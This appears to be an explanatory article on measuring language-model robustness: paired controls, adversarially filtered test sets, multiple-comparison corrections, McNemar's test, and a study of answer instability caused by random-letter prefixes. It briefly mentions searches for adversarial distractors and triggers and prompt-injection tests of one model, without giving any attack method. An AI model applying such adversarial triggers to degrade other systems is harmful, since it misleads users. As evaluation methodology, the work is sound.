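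It is better to collect several answers per problem and average their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant if researchers compare only total scores, and by 8 if they compare the models problem by problem. If they also average over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

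Another control is to add a neutral sentence of the same length as the distractor. In the pen problem, this could be "The weather outside was mild." If that sentence causes as many errors as the one about the neighbour's pencils, the errors aren't due to the mention of pencils.

The control should also be selected from as many candidates as the attack. If the researchers chose the most harmful of 20 distractors, they should compare it with the most harmful of 20 neutral sentences. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) selected the most harmful of many randomly generated triggers for a classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another. This lowered the classifier's accuracy to 0% and 3.45% on two types of example, so a more sophisticated search could lower it little further.

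People should solve the altered problems too, but not the same people who solved the originals, since they might remember the answers. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) tested people as well as models on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. People scored far higher than models without special training, but the alterations lowered people's accuracy by about as much as the models' on average. Without the human results, the models' whole loss might have looked like a weakness that only machines have. Changes to sentence structure affected people most, while the models were least stable when single words changed.

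### Fixing the score

A robustness test needs an exact definition of success. In the text of their proposal for the AIMO contest, Štefánik and colleagues count a model as robust only if it solves all the variants, but under their formula it is fragile only if it fails most of them. A model that solves six of ten variants is therefore robust under the formula but fragile by the definition in the text.

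The organisers also planned to leave out unclear cases, such as problems that a model doesn't solve reliably even in their original form. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the share of fragile cases among the remaining problems can't be taken as the share in the full set.

The choice of statistical method can also change the result. When Długosz and colleagues re-examined GSM-Symbolic, they found significant changes for ten models with their first method and eight with the method they finally used. They had a good reason to switch, because some of the first calculations hadn't converged. But researchers who choose a method after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the result they want.

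Variants of the same problem don't count as independent evidence. Miller's example is MGSM, which has 250 school problems, each in several languages, for a total of 2,500. The standard error of a model's score was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 as independent, but 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. The fifty versions that Mirzadeh and colleagues made from each template need to be grouped in the same way.

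A study with many comparisons will also produce some significant results by chance. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French texts with two levels of alteration and four measures, for 48 comparisons in total. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would be significant even if the alterations had no effect. The paper therefore applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

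### Sets made of one model's failures

Suppose models A and B each fail a random 10% of 1,000 variants, and researchers keep only the 100 that A failed. A's recorded score on this set is 0%, while B's is about 90%, although the two are equally good. If A answered them again, it would also score about 90%, because its failures were random. Real failures are partly random and partly persistent, so A's new score would usually be between 0% and 90%. Either way, the set understates A's ability and isn't a fair way to compare it with B.

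In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias with 18 language models and four collections of language and common-sense questions. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations, removed the questions these classifiers usually got right, and tested all 18 models on the rest.

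Filtering with a strong model made the questions harder for nearly every model. On one collection, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But when the filter used a model's own representations, that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

Stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. CatAttack's search had a similar bias towards faulty problems.

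Selection against one model can still produce a useful test for others. Hong and colleagues used GPT-OSS to select distractors, then tested nine other models. Those models lost 9 to 20 points more on these distractors than on an earlier set of medical distractors. Part of the difference may come from how GPT-OSS wrote the distractors rather than from the selection. Researchers can also use several models to select the items and leave all of those models out of the ranking.

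### Fixed sets and repeated attacks

Researchers can give every model the same fixed set or run the attack again on each new model:

| | Fixed set | Attack repeated on each model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People check the variants once, and each new model only has to answer them | The search may need 100 queries per problem, as in MathAttack, and people have to check the new variants |
| Comparability | All models get the same problems | Models get different problems, and the result depends on how well the search works on each |
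| Leakage | Public variants can enter training data | The variants are new, though models may have seen the originals |

A fixed set can also miss weaknesses that a search would find, as it did in the prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 5.

Generating new variants by a fixed procedure is a compromise. Templates like those in GSM-Symbolic can supply a new batch for each round of testing, with every model in the round answering the same batch. *GSM-SEM* (2026) also produces new variants on every run, without relabeling. In its strictest setting, 14 models had an average drop rate of about 28%. The paper also provides three fixed sets checked by people, which make results easier to compare but can leak.

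Keeping the test problems secret is another protection. For the AIMO contest, the organisers planned to keep 30 problems on their own servers and run participants' programs there without an internet connection. Testing eight models this way gives about 240 cases, but they all depend on the same 30 problems.

### Flips behind a stable average

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, published in July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured how much a model's success rates on individual questions can change while its average stays stable. They put meaningless text in front of questions and compared each model's success rate on every question with and without it.

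The text consisted of random strings of three to eight letters, such as "qzdk" and "grfogdm". The researchers made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They took 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA (graduate-level science). Many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation, but none of the four sets is a set of math word problems. Eight models, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using each text twice.

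The study's main measure, instability, is the average size of the change in success rate per question, whether up or down. If the text lowers a model's successes on one question from 18 of 20 to 8 and raises them on another from 8 to 18, the average change is zero, but the instability is 50 percentage points. The study also measures the average drop on the tenth of questions where the success rate fell most.

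Chance alone would make both measures positive, since success rates vary from one group of 20 answers to the next. The researchers estimated this effect by drawing both groups from the answers given without added text, then subtracted it from each measure. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the correction lowered measured instability from 6.7 to 4.6 points and the loss on the worst tenth from 36.8 to 26.2.

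They also checked the worst-tenth figure by choosing the questions with half of the answers and measuring the loss with the other half. This avoids the bias of selecting and scoring on the same answers. These are the MMLU-Pro results, with accuracy in percent and the rest in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without text | Net change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth | Same loss, separate answers |
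|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 26.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

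GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but it fell about 20 points on its worst tenth of questions, and gains on other questions offset the loss. The most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

Across all four collections, the net change was within one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and collection. Exceptions included Gemini's gain of 8.5 points on GPQA and DeepSeek's loss of 5.9 on SimpleQA. The study's figures are changes in success rates over repeated answers, not flips between single runs, so they aren't comparable with attack success rates.

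The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise doesn't explain this, because two halves of the same model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. We would therefore learn little about one model from the questions that another failed because of meaningless text. Hong and colleagues' distractors, however, transferred between models, probably because each suggested a specific wrong answer.

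The researchers can't fully explain the instability. Questions that language models had flagged as ambiguous weren't more affected than others. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and uncertainty didn't predict whether the text would help or hurt. Models tend to repeat words already in their context, but random letters gave them almost nothing relevant to copy.

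On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 labeled 61.6% of the GPT-5.4 errors that appeared with the text as calculation mistakes. One question required calculating 22 ÷ 2 + 9. GPT-5.4 began its answer with 19 both with and without the text. Without the text, it then worked out that 11 + 9 = 20 and corrected itself, but with the text, it wrote 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer.

A model that reasons first has more chances to catch such a slip. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, though more reasoning didn't always reduce them further. The instability figures in the table are therefore higher than would be expected when people use these models for mathematics with reasoning switched on.

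As few as ten tokens caused some instability, as did web pages, random words and earlier questions with their answers, so the effect isn't limited to long strings of nonsense. It also persists as models improve. In a separate test of Gemma 4 (12B), the training that turns a base model into a chatbot raised accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the loss on the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

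### Reading a result

Suppose a model solves 950 of 1,000 problems. After researchers add a distractor, 30 right answers become wrong and 25 wrong answers become right, so the model solves 945. Accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points, from 95.0% to 94.5%, and the attack success rate is 30 ÷ 950 = 3.2%.

McNemar's test, a paired test, shows whether the net loss could be due to chance. As *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it uses only the items whose result changed. If the distractor is as likely to help as to hurt, the 55 flips behave like 55 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 25 is

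p = 2 × P(at least 30 heads in 55 tosses) ≈ 0.59

The net change is therefore not significant. To be significant, the 55 flips would have to split at least 36 to 19 (p ≈ 0.03), a net loss of 1.7 points.

This doesn't prove that the distractor is harmless. Miller's formula for paired results gives a standard error of about √55 ÷ 1,000, or 0.74 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.0. The test also doesn't measure how unstable the answers are.

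Suppose the researchers rerun the unaltered problems, and 24 of the 950 right answers become wrong. The "success rate" without any distractor is 24 ÷ 950 = 2.5%, so only about six of the 30 failures, or 0.6% of the solved problems, can be attributed to the distractor.

Whether those six are a real effect depends on which problems failed. If all 24 problems that failed in the rerun also failed with the distractor, six failed only with the distractor and none failed only in the rerun. The same test gives p = 2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03, which is some evidence of an effect. If no problem failed both times, the comparison is 30 against 24, and p is about 0.50. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each problem, not just the totals.

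The gains may also be chance. Suppose a model always solves 902 of the problems, never solves two, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 96. It solves 950 on average, and in a rerun about 24 right answers become wrong and 24 wrong answers become right. The number of right answers that become wrong could easily be anywhere from 16 to 32, so a single rerun can't show whether the distractor caused six failures or none.
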